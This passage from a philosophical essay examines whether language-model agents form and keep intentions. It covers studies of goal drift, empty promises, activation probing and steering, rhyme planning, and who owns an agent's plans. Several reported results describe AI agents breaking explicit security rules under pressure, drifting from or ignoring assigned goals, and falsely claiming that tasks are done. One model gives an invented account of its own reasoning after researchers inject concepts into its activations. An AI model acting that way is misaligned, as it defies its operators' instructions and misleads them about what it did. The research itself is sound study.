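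If the robot is considering giving up deliveries to keep the corridors quiet, this standard is itself in question. The change will nearly always look bad when judged by the robot's present goal, which is the point of the finality argument, and good when judged by the new one, since a robot that wants quiet corridors will be glad it stopped making noise in them. Neither judgment helps much, so the robot has to judge the change by other values it keeps, such as maintaining the staff's trust.

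These lasting values can also support the robot's existing commitments. Suppose that at noon it adopts quiet corridors as its goal, with a parcel still due at three. If it still values the staff's trust, it has a reason to deliver the parcel and can remain settled on the trip, even though it no longer cares about deliveries for their own sake. If nothing it now values supports the trip, the robot will presumably drop it. If it could foresee at nine that it would drop the trip, it was in the same position as the woman with the toxin and couldn't have intended to go. It could at most have arranged for another robot to make the trip.

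How often an agent expects to revise its goals also matters. Let *r* be the chance that it revises its final goal on a given day, and suppose that any revision would cancel all its plans. A plan that takes *t* days then survives with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If *r* is 1 percent, the chance of surviving is 99 percent for a plan that takes a day, 74 percent for one that takes a month, and under 3 percent for one that takes a year. The same agent could therefore be settled on an afternoon's deliveries but hardly on a year-long project. Assuming that a revision cancels every plan makes this the worst case, because a new goal will often support many of the old plans.

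### Drift in language model agents

Every change of plan or goal so far has had a reason. An agent revises a goal for a reason when something it has learned or come to value explains the change. If the robot turns round for the inhaler and then learns that the message was a mistake, it should go back to the parcel. An agent *drifts* when its behaviour moves away from its goal without such a reason. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests measuring commitment in learned agents by checking whether a score for intending a goal stays high until the agent meets one of Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping it. The measure therefore has the same problem as their definition when a robot gives up the parcel for something more urgent.

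Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never instructed it to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the original goal. A fall from 80 percent to 60 percent, for example, gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt merely stated a profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models to ignore everything except their goal reduced drift considerably.

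In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means to cutting emissions, then switch back at the right time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 simulated quarters, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Copying can also make a model look steadfast, because a model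 that starts by buying the right stocks can resist every hostile email just by repeating itself. Stable behaviour is therefore weak evidence of commitment, unless the agent also changes course when its goal requires it.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Some models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones, a failure of what Bratman calls means-end coherence.

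Menon and colleagues also rewrote a model's system prompt halfway through, reversing its goal without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched. The models that kept the old goal may have missed the new instructions or chosen to ignore them. The results also depended on the task. When the models had to rank hospital patients by whether they had insurance, most recovered well after taking over from a model that had drifted.

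Drift can be hard to distinguish from revision made for a reason. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check. Comments in the code argued against the rule, and by the ninth task GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini hardly ever broke the rule. In most of the tests, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more likely to abandon rules that went against security or privacy than rules that protected them.

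A comment warning that passwords in source code can leak gives a reason to leave them out, and a second model that judged the transcripts classified many of the violations as deliberate. So some of this behaviour looks like revision for a reason, even though it broke an explicit instruction. But violations tended to increase as the comments accumulated, and an agent that was only weighing reasons should not be swayed much more by the tenth statement of the same point than by the first. One could test this by telling the agent that the security problem has been solved. If it broke the rule because of the problem, it should go back to following the rule.

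Agents can also lose a goal by forgetting it. Many summarise their history when it gets too long, and Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that the summaries can leave out standing instructions that the agent had reliably followed while they were visible. The agent then stops following them without having a reason to, much as a person who meant to post a letter might forget.

An obvious remedy is to keep the agent's plans outside the model, in a store that ordinary software enforces. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested this on puzzle games, distinguishing between dropping a plan and losing track of which object it was about. With the store, the agent never abandoned its plan. Without it, the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step, though it didn't confuse the objects. But the study had only three runs per condition on one game, and no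 agent completed a level. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the agent without the store never saw the plan, which the software worked out only for scoring, so it is odd to say that the agent abandoned it.

### Promises that nothing will carry out

A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to act before the user writes again. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current reply that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. Unlike drift, this fault is present from the moment the agent makes the promise.

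One study tested models on 293 requests, such as reminders and messages to pass on later. When four small, openly available models had no tools and no information about their situation, 45.9 percent of their replies failed, mostly by making an empty promise and otherwise by falsely reporting that the job was already done. The automatic judge counted too many replies as failures, but even after a cautious correction the rate was at least 31.5 percent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also the judge, failed in only 4.4 percent of its replies. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked.

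A promise that can't be kept may still have an intention behind it. A woman who means to call her sister in the morning but dies overnight did intend to call. A model that nobody has told whether it will run again might likewise be wrong about its future. Telling the small models the facts reduced their failures to 25.0 percent.

The cases in which a model could have kept its promise are more revealing. When Tang and colleagues gave the small models a scheduling tool, the models didn't try to use it for 7.6 percent of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2 percent. A model that will stop running at the end of its reply can set the reminder only before then, so if it promises one and doesn't set it, it has missed its last chance to take a necessary step. Telling the small models the facts about their situation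 didn't lower their failure rate in these cases. Directly instructing them to use the tool or admit that they couldn't help lowered it by 4.4 percentage points, but also made them refuse more of the reminders that they could have set.

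## Whether language models contain anything that works as an intention

When a chatbot promises a reminder and never sets it, an outside observer can't tell whether it had a plan and lost it or never had one. An engineer could check an IRMA robot's plan store. A language model has no such store, but researchers can record its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every word. If anything inside the model does the job of the delivery robot's task entry, it is probably among them.

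Examining a model's internal computation is more reliable than asking the model what it is doing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, added 36 and 59. One group of internal signals computed that the sum was near 92, and another computed that it ended in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Such reports aren't always wrong. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations.

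### Five marks of an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams proposed a test in a preprint called "Intention-like representations in language models?", which he explains in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. Drawing heavily on Bratman, he lists five features that philosophers associate with intentions and asks how many of them any state inside a language model has:

- *Directive function*: the state's job is to bring something about.
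- *Distality*: it can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
- *Abstraction*: it can leave details open, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- *Planning*: it leads the agent to look for means and rules out options that conflict with it.
- *Commitment*: it settles on one course among several, and stays settled unless there is a good reason to reopen the question.

Williams doesn't offer the list as a definition. He thinks a state could have some of these features, or have them to some degree, and there might then be no clear answer to whether it is an intention.

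Intentions differ from beliefs in their directive function. If the fridge turns out to be empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should give up the belief, while someone who intends to put beer in it should go to the shop. The belief describes the world and the intention directs action, just as the robot's map describes the corridors and its task entry sends it down one of them. The two are easy to confuse in a language model, because an activation associated with the word "rabbit" might record that the text has mentioned a rabbit, or it might be pushing the model towards writing "rabbit".

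"Function" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a state has a directive function if it causes the right sort of behaviour. In the stronger sense, which Butlin uses, the state must also exist because it caused that sort of behaviour in the past. A state that now steers a model's own writing may instead have developed because it helped the model to predict other people's text. Williams concludes that some models may have directive states in the stronger sense while others have them only in the weaker one.

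### Finding a signal and showing that the model uses it

Researchers often look for internal states with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

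A successful probe shows that a model contains certain information, but the model may not use it. The results also depend on what researchers choose to probe for. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that probing an Othello network for "black or white" gives very different results from probing it for "mine or yours".

To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the model behaves differently. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this for simple tasks. If a model reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", it will continue with "down". They found that a few *attention heads*, the parts of the network that move information from one word to another, carry a compact representation of the task, which they called a *function vector*.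 If researchers add the vector for opposites while a model reads only the word "common", the model will produce "rare".

Function vectors are the first of the two kinds of state that Williams tests. They direct what the model does and are abstract, since the same vector works for many different words. But a function vector is more like a skill that has been switched on than a decision. These experiments don't show that it rules out other tasks or leads the model to look for means.

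### Planning a rhyme

The other kind of state appears in Lindsey and colleagues' work on poems. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces one word at a time, so it could have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. To test this, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model with 30 million *features*, many of which become active for a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

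They then tested this on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model was more likely to end the line with "habit", and the words leading up to the ending also changed. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In one poem whose first line ended with "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after "green" was inserted, even though this didn't rhyme.

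That line is good evidence that the state directs the model and doesn't just represent what the model has read. If inserting "green" had only misled the model about how the first line ended, the model should have written a word that rhymes with "green". If the insertion had only made green a likely topic, the word could have appeared anywhere in the line.

The evidence has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their stand-in model may have missed planning in the others, or the model may not always plan. They say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Outsiders can't repeat the work because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights.

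Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore used a much simpler method on 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They took first lines that ended in each of ten rhyme sounds and calculated the average activation at the end of the line for each sound. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they used the difference:

*s* = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

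They added *s* to the model's activations at a single point near the end of the first line. One of Google's Gemma 2 models had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with *s* added it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but the models worst at rhyming, adding *s* produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

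This result is less clear than the one with "green". Because *s* comes from first lines with different endings, adding it might only make the model represent the first line as ending in "-ight". The model would then have something like a false belief about the first line, and would rhyme with that ending as usual.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. They took second lines that the models had written without interference, removed the first line and the final word, and had the same model fill in the missing word. One fragment, "And stood for years, enduring every", had originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance, although there was no longer anything to rhyme with. This suggests that the models had chosen the earlier words partly to prepare for the rhyme. Similarly, when Maar and colleagues steered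 a model's answer to a question from "an eye" towards "a heart", the model became more likely to write "a", one word before the noun.

A rhyme is a very small plan, and the model carries it out within about ten words. But the plan has the structure Bratman describes, in which an end the agent has already chosen guides its choice of means.

### Crossing a grid

An agent that has to get somewhere is more like the delivery robot. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way,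 it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

When Arghal and colleagues took away the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards it. An agent that wanted the key only to open the door should have ignored it, so fetching the key when there is a door may not be means-end reasoning either. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

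They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly, and it usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. The decoded map helped explain the model's mistakes, since on average 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. Still, when the model moves the wrong way, it may be moving toward the goal's position as represented in its activations.

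A map only describes, so it is at most the belief half of the story. To look for the other half, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once:

| What the decoder had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

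So the activations contain some information about moves that the model hasn't made yet. But a decoder could beat random guessing without finding a plan, just by learning that paths often continue in the same direction. The researchers also tried changing the activations, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with "rabbit". Changing a single layer at the points where their probes had worked had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. The researchers therefore leave open whether the model uses the map and the plan they decoded.

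An overlapping team took up this problem in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using the same model on a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a door. They wanted to know whether the model's moves made sense given its own beliefs and values. They decoded its beliefs with probes and estimated from its past moves how much it valued being in each position. The *belief-action gap* for a move *a* is

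*R* = max<sub>*a*′</sub> 𝔼[*V*(*a*′)] − 𝔼[*V*(*a*)]

where *V*(*a*) is the value of the position that *a* leads to, and 𝔼 averages over the positions where the model might believe it is. If stepping right is worth 3 on average and the model makes a step worth 1, the gap is 2.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Yet reasoning made the model's position harder to decode. On combinations of position, key and door that the probe hadn't seen in training, its accuracy at locating the model fell from 34.8 percent before reasoning to 13.1 percent afterwards. The model's moves apparently became more consistent with its beliefs without the beliefs becoming more precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in a certain direction and walked into it anyway.

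These gaps depend on estimates of the model's values, and those estimates were poor. They predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Part of the improvement might come from better estimates of those values.

The same study gives the most detailed account of how a model reaches a decision. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. They defined *commitment* as the earliest point after which its preferred move stayed the same. The model changed its preference six times on average before reaching this point, which typically came about halfway through its reasoning. When the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 *tokens* (words or parts of words).

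Commitment here means only that the model's preference has changed for the last time, which is weaker than what Williams means by it. Any series of preferences that ends has a last change, so even a series of coin tosses would have a point of "commitment". The relevant test is how hard the choice is to change after that point, and it was fairly easy to change. Inserting a single sentence that recommended another move usually changed the choice, even when the model had been almost certain.

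The researchers also tried to change the model's choice by altering a stretch of activations from which they could tell quite well how decided the model was. Pushing these activations towards a particular move worked in 3.6 percent of cases, no better than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch with activations from another decision worked in 20.8 percent. Replacing the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision was much more effective. The model then gave the other decision's move a probability of 60 to 67 percent, and its own original move only 13 to 17 percent. For an agent that reasons in writing, the nearest thing to a task entry may be the text it has already written, which would explain why the agent is so easy to redirect.

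### Recognising what someone else intends

A model can also represent intentions that aren't its own. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied whether models represent what a person wants when she shares something she has made. Each message ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Earlier in the message, the sender said either that she was proud of it or that she wanted blunt criticism. In all six models tested, a probe distinguished the two purposes perfectly, even in phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that only checked which words were present did no better than chance.

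The models didn't always act on this information. Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback to about a third of the people who only wanted recognition. Two of the other five models did much the same, and the remaining three usually replied suitably. When Kwon added a direction related to the sender's purpose to Qwen2.5-3B's activations, its share of suitable replies rose from 65 to 98 percent.

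The purpose was easiest to decode at layer 24, but the direction he first tried there didn't improve the replies. He succeeded only with a differently calculated direction at layer 30. So the layer where a state is easiest to decode is not always a good layer for changing what the model does.

Kwon's finding concerns the sender's intention, not the model's. A waiter who sees that a customer wants to leave has a belief about the customer's intention, whether or not he intends to bring the bill. Similarly, a signal that researchers label "wants recognition" describes the sender, even if it affects the model's reply. Anyone who searches a model for intentions could easily mistake such a signal for the model's own intention, particularly since language models learn from text full of people wanting things.

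### From representations to intentions

Goldstein and Levinstein make the most systematic case that language models have minds in the everyday sense, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with representation, and take five conditions for it from the main philosophical approaches. Internal states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection, such as evolution or training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. For example, relations between a model's representations of colours mirror relations between the colours.

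They also reply to the objection that a system trained to predict words can only parrot them. In their view, it is an open question whether a model comes to represent the world in order to predict text, and the Othello network suggests that it can. That network was trained only to predict moves, yet it developed a representation of the board.

Besides having representations, a system with beliefs and desires must be disposed to act on them, and Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that language models meet this condition. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Its behaviour in games suggests that the outputs might be, but Goldstein and Levinstein regard the evidence as inconclusive. Even if they had shown that a model has both beliefs and desires, this wouldn't establish that it has intentions, since Ed wanted to hit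 back and expected to do it without having decided to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have those kinds. The rhyme experiments don't refute this, because they show at most that a model was aiming to end a line with "rabbit". A person can aim to write a word without meaning anything by it, for example when copying a sentence in a language they don't know.

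Williams's view falls between these positions. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he calls the result "a mixed bag". He finds fairly strong evidence for distality and abstraction, though he notes that nobody knows how distant or abstract these states can get. He also finds some evidence of directive function, subject to the complication about training. He has since become more positive, at least about art. According to an abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*, he and his co-authors think some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have considered necessary for making a work of art.

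Of the most important features, planning has the best support. When researchers changed a planned ending, the words before it changed to fit, and they found signs of such planning in every model they tested. A state that guides the choice of means also directs what the model does, so the same experiments support directive function, at least in the weaker sense.

Commitment has the least support. In the poem about the carrot, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and Williams points out that both influenced what the model wrote. If the software then draws the last word at random, the poem may end one way on most runs and another way on the rest. A person who intends to spend a week in Denmark doesn't also partly intend to spend that week in Thailand. Williams thinks this lack of commitment may be a lasting feature of such networks, since a bias towards one ending is good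 enough for the task.

His point does not depend on the random draw. Lindsey and colleagues had their model take the most probable word each time, and the rival features were still active. The question is whether settling on one ending rules out the others.

### Whether internal evidence is enough

Friedman and Duede think Williams's conclusion about commitment is premature, because people also keep alternatives in mind. A woman may book a table at a restaurant near a pub in case the restaurant's kitchen is closed. The pub affects her choice, but she is still settled on the restaurant. Perhaps "habit" is a similar alternative, which affects what the model writes even though the model is settled on another word.

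They are right that someone can be committed to a plan even if an alternative has some influence. But the woman's fallback matters only if something goes wrong with her first plan, and it is clear which plan comes first. To show that "rabbit" and "habit" are related like this, researchers would have to find that the model sticks to "rabbit" when the features for "habit" get slightly stronger, and switches when "rabbit" no longer fits. If the chance of "habit" rises steadily as its features get stronger, the two words are competing and neither is a plan.

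Friedman and Duede argue more broadly that no study of internal states can by itself identify a mental state. The usual method is to list what a belief or an intention does and then look for an activation that does it. They object that different mental states can look the same in any one setting. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. While she is preparing the defence, her acceptance guides her reasoning just as a belief would. The difference shows only when the situation changes, such as when she must decide whether to leave him alone with her savings. A probe trained on one kind of example would probably fail to detect the difference.

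They support this with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark using an electric field, and two fish that meet adjust their signals to avoid jamming each other. Scientists had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey affects only a small part of the field. They then tried signals that covered only a small part of the fish and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models in the same way, by varying their instructions, the requests they receive, the tools they can use and how much of the conversation they can see.

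This is a fair criticism of studies that rely on probes alone. It applies less to the rhyme experiments, in which the researchers judged every change to the activations by what the model then wrote. The test with the missing last word, one of the best pieces of evidence for planning, didn't involve looking inside the models. But only the activations could show that "rabbit" was a candidate before the line began. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, which makes an outcome certain, can show what a choice was for, but not whether the agent had settled on it beforehand.

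The main weakness of the internal studies is that the models had so little to do. A line of verse takes a moment to write, and on the grids the model chose each move from scratch. Even the stability of the rhyme plan may be weak evidence of an intention. In this kind of network, later words can't alter the activations at an earlier line break, and in one of the Gemma models, two attention heads keep reading from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. The plan therefore stays the same because nothing can rewrite it, whether or not the model has good reason to reconsider.

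A better experiment, whether on models or people, would include a wait before the action. For example, an agent could agree at nine to make a delivery at three in the afternoon, and receive better offers in between. Researchers could look for whatever stores the plan during the wait, in the activations or in the agent's notes, and change "room 12" to "room 14" there, as they could in the robot's task entry. The studies of goal drift put agents under this sort of pressure but measured only their behaviour, while the studies of activations ended before the agent faced any such pressure.

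## Whose intention it would be

An agent that agrees at nine to make a delivery at three can intend to make it only if that same agent will be there to act. A man can intend to catch the 5:10 train, but he can't in the same way intend his sister to catch it. He can want her to catch it, or intend to persuade her, but the decision is hers. Deciding early is useful because the person who decides will later act on the decision without needing to be persuaded, whereas a decision about what someone else will do amounts to a request or a forecast.

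With a language model agent, unlike with a person, it is often unclear whether the one that decided is also the one that acts. Thousands of instances can share the same weights, each instance can play a different character, and ordinary software can pass one instance's notes to another. We can't apply Keshet's requirement that an agent take its actions as its own until we know whether the agent is the weights, an instance, a character, or a group of instances connected by software.

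### Weights, instances, characters and whole agents

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what "I" could refer to when a language model produces it. If a chatbot writes that it is still learning and that this conversation will help it improve, "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation, because any retraining will come later. If it denies having made a remark that appears only in another chat window, "I" refers to something confined to this conversation. Shanahan sees no need to choose between these uses. But he sets aside systems with tools and lasting memory, which are the ones that have plans to carry out. A plan needs someone to act on it, even if "I" can refer to different things from one sentence to the next.

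A model's lasting values are most naturally attributed to its weights, since training shapes them and every conversation uses them. But the weights stay the same whether an agent decides on room 12 or the front desk, so being settled on room 12 can't be a state of the weights alone. One instance might also be settled on delivering a parcel while another with the same weights is settled on sending it back. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the philosopher David Chalmers denies that the weights are what we talk to, partly because they behave too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires.

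An instance changes when it makes a decision, but the philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. Successive steps may run in different data centres, and he thinks only the text so far and the similarity of the weights connect them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads also pass along stored activations from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). Links like these carry the plan to end a line with "rabbit".

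Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity bound to a memory thread, according to *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a Lehigh University lecture abstract. On this view, the same entity continues even if the company switches the conversation to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model can't use the old model's activations and has to compute its own from the text. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit" instead of the planned "rabbit". Moving the same model to another server is less disruptive, since it recomputes nearly the same activations, including the plan. Chalmers may be right about what we talk to, but a thread that loses its plan in a switch hasn't revised that plan for a reason.

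The intention could also belong to the character that a model plays. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improvising actor. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. It had never settled on an object, though it could have by writing one down in hidden notes. Shanahan and colleagues hold that it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that the characters can appear to have intentions but there is no underlying agent that has any.

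Shanahan and colleagues' argument concerns models that haven't yet been trained with reinforcement learning, and the rhyme experiments suggest that later models do choose some words in advance. The comparison with acting also works less well once a model has tools. An actor who says on stage that he will post a letter needn't intend to post one, but if he then leaves the theatre, buys a stamp and posts it, he presumably does intend to. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once an agent can send emails, it matters less whether it is acting for itself or playing the part of someone who does.

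Characters may also be more stable than the comparison suggests. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which researchers recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between the roles. Beckmann and Butlin think models may tend to settle into a few stable characters, above all the helpful assistant. Since each character has its own values, it is natural to attribute final goals to a character.

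They also ran a small test of what sustains a character. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B a conversation that had led it to play a conscious being, then asked ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they altered only the stored activations from its own earlier replies, it called itself a language model every time. The character evidently depended on states the instance stored, which makes it hard to treat the character as a separate owner of the intention.

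*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares these conversations to a game of Dungeons & Dragons between two people, and argues that the characters are real minds that don't have to be inside the model. This is more plausible for a companion in a long chat than for an agent that works overnight with nobody talking to it.

The last candidate is the whole agent, including its notes and tools. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats an agent's memory, including the commitments stored there, as part of its continuing identity. The best argument for this candidate is that only the whole agent can deliver a parcel, since neither a set of weights nor a character can move one by itself.

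### A plan left in a file

At nine, the language model that runs the delivery robot accepts a job and writes "Parcel to room 12 at 15:00" in a file. At noon, the software clears its history. At two, a fresh instance with the same weights starts up, reads the file and makes the delivery. Whether the robot has kept an intention depends on who owned it:

| Owner | What happened at two o'clock |
|---|---|
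| The weights | The owner was the same as before, but nothing in it had ever recorded the plan |
| The instance | A new agent received an instruction from an old one |
| The character | The owner kept its intention, if the fresh instance plays the same character |
| The whole agent | The owner kept its intention, if the file still governs what it does |

The fresh instance may intend to make the delivery in any case, like the clerk who files letters on instructions. The dispute is about what was intended that morning. If the intention belonged to the instance running then, and that instance knew its history would be gone by noon, it could have intended only to leave instructions.

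A man who forgets each day's events overnight might rely on a diary. On Monday he writes "Visit Anna, Tuesday, 3 pm", and on Tuesday he reads the entry and goes. Most people would say he kept his intention. He still knows who Anna is and wants to see her, and if he discovered that a neighbour had forged the entry, he would no longer regard it as his plan. A new employee who finds her predecessor's list on the desk may do everything on it just as reliably, but she has taken over someone else's plans.

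The fresh instance is like the man in one respect, because it has the same weights and will probably judge reasons much as the first instance did. It is less clear that it would care who wrote the file, because some of Menon and colleagues' models readily continued another model's drift. An experimenter could give an agent the same plan twice, attributing it once to the agent's own earlier work and once to a colleague, and then offer the agent a slightly better job. If it gave up both plans equally easily, the file would be functioning like the predecessor's list.

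Memory loss doesn't always threaten a person's identity. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is because human identity depends on several systems at once, and proposes building agents the same way. According to the paper, an agent whose history has just been summarised behaves like a different entity. Clearing the history is more drastic than moving an instance to another server, because the instance that starts after clearing can only read the file and can't rebuild the activations that accompanied the original decision.

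A file also has no effect until the agent reads it. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish between information an agent has stored and information that is active when it chooses. Suppose the robot has to reach room 12 by three and also leave the goods lift free for the caterers. Let *p* mean that the first requirement is in the text the model is reading, *q* that the second is, and ◇ "at some step during the trip". Then

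◇(*p* ∧ *q*) ⇒ ◇*p* ∧ ◇*q*

but the reverse doesn't follow. The software might retrieve the deadline at one step and the rule about the lift at another. The robot could then state both correctly if someone asked about each in turn, and still take the goods lift because only the deadline was active when it chose. Perrier and Bennett therefore propose two scores. One is the share of periods in which every item was active at some point, and the other is the share in which all of them were active together. An agent might score 10 out of 10 on the first and 4 out of 10 on the second. For a plan with several conditions, the second score is the better guide to whether the agent is settled on the plan as a whole.

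Copying creates a problem that keeping a diary doesn't. If the software starts two fresh instances by mistake, both may read the file and set off for room 12. One instruction can have two recipients, but it is odd for the owner of one intention to go down two corridors at once. Someone who thinks the intention belongs to the whole agent can reply that the agent includes the software that starts the instances, so it has made a mistake like posting the same letter twice. That seems right if the copies report back to a common store. If they never communicate again, there are now two agents, and at most one of them can deliver the parcel.

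### Telling intended words from planted ones

A good forgery could deceive the man with the diary. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers did something similar to language models by planting a trace of an intention in the models' activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports several such experiments. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", the researchers recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. They could then add the pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation.

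In the first experiment, the researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time when it was injected at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice one.

In the experiment most relevant to ownership, researchers showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote its answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Then they asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually said it hadn't meant to. But when they had added the pattern for "bread" to its activations while it read the sentence, it was more likely to claim that it had meant to say the word, and it sometimes invented an explanation.

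They repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 said it hadn't meant the word, but only when it was added in layers around the middle of the model. The effect was similarly strong in Opus 4 and weaker in many other models. Adding the pattern later, while the model processed the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. The models' answers must therefore have depended on a state from before the word appeared, as well as on whether the word suited the sentence.

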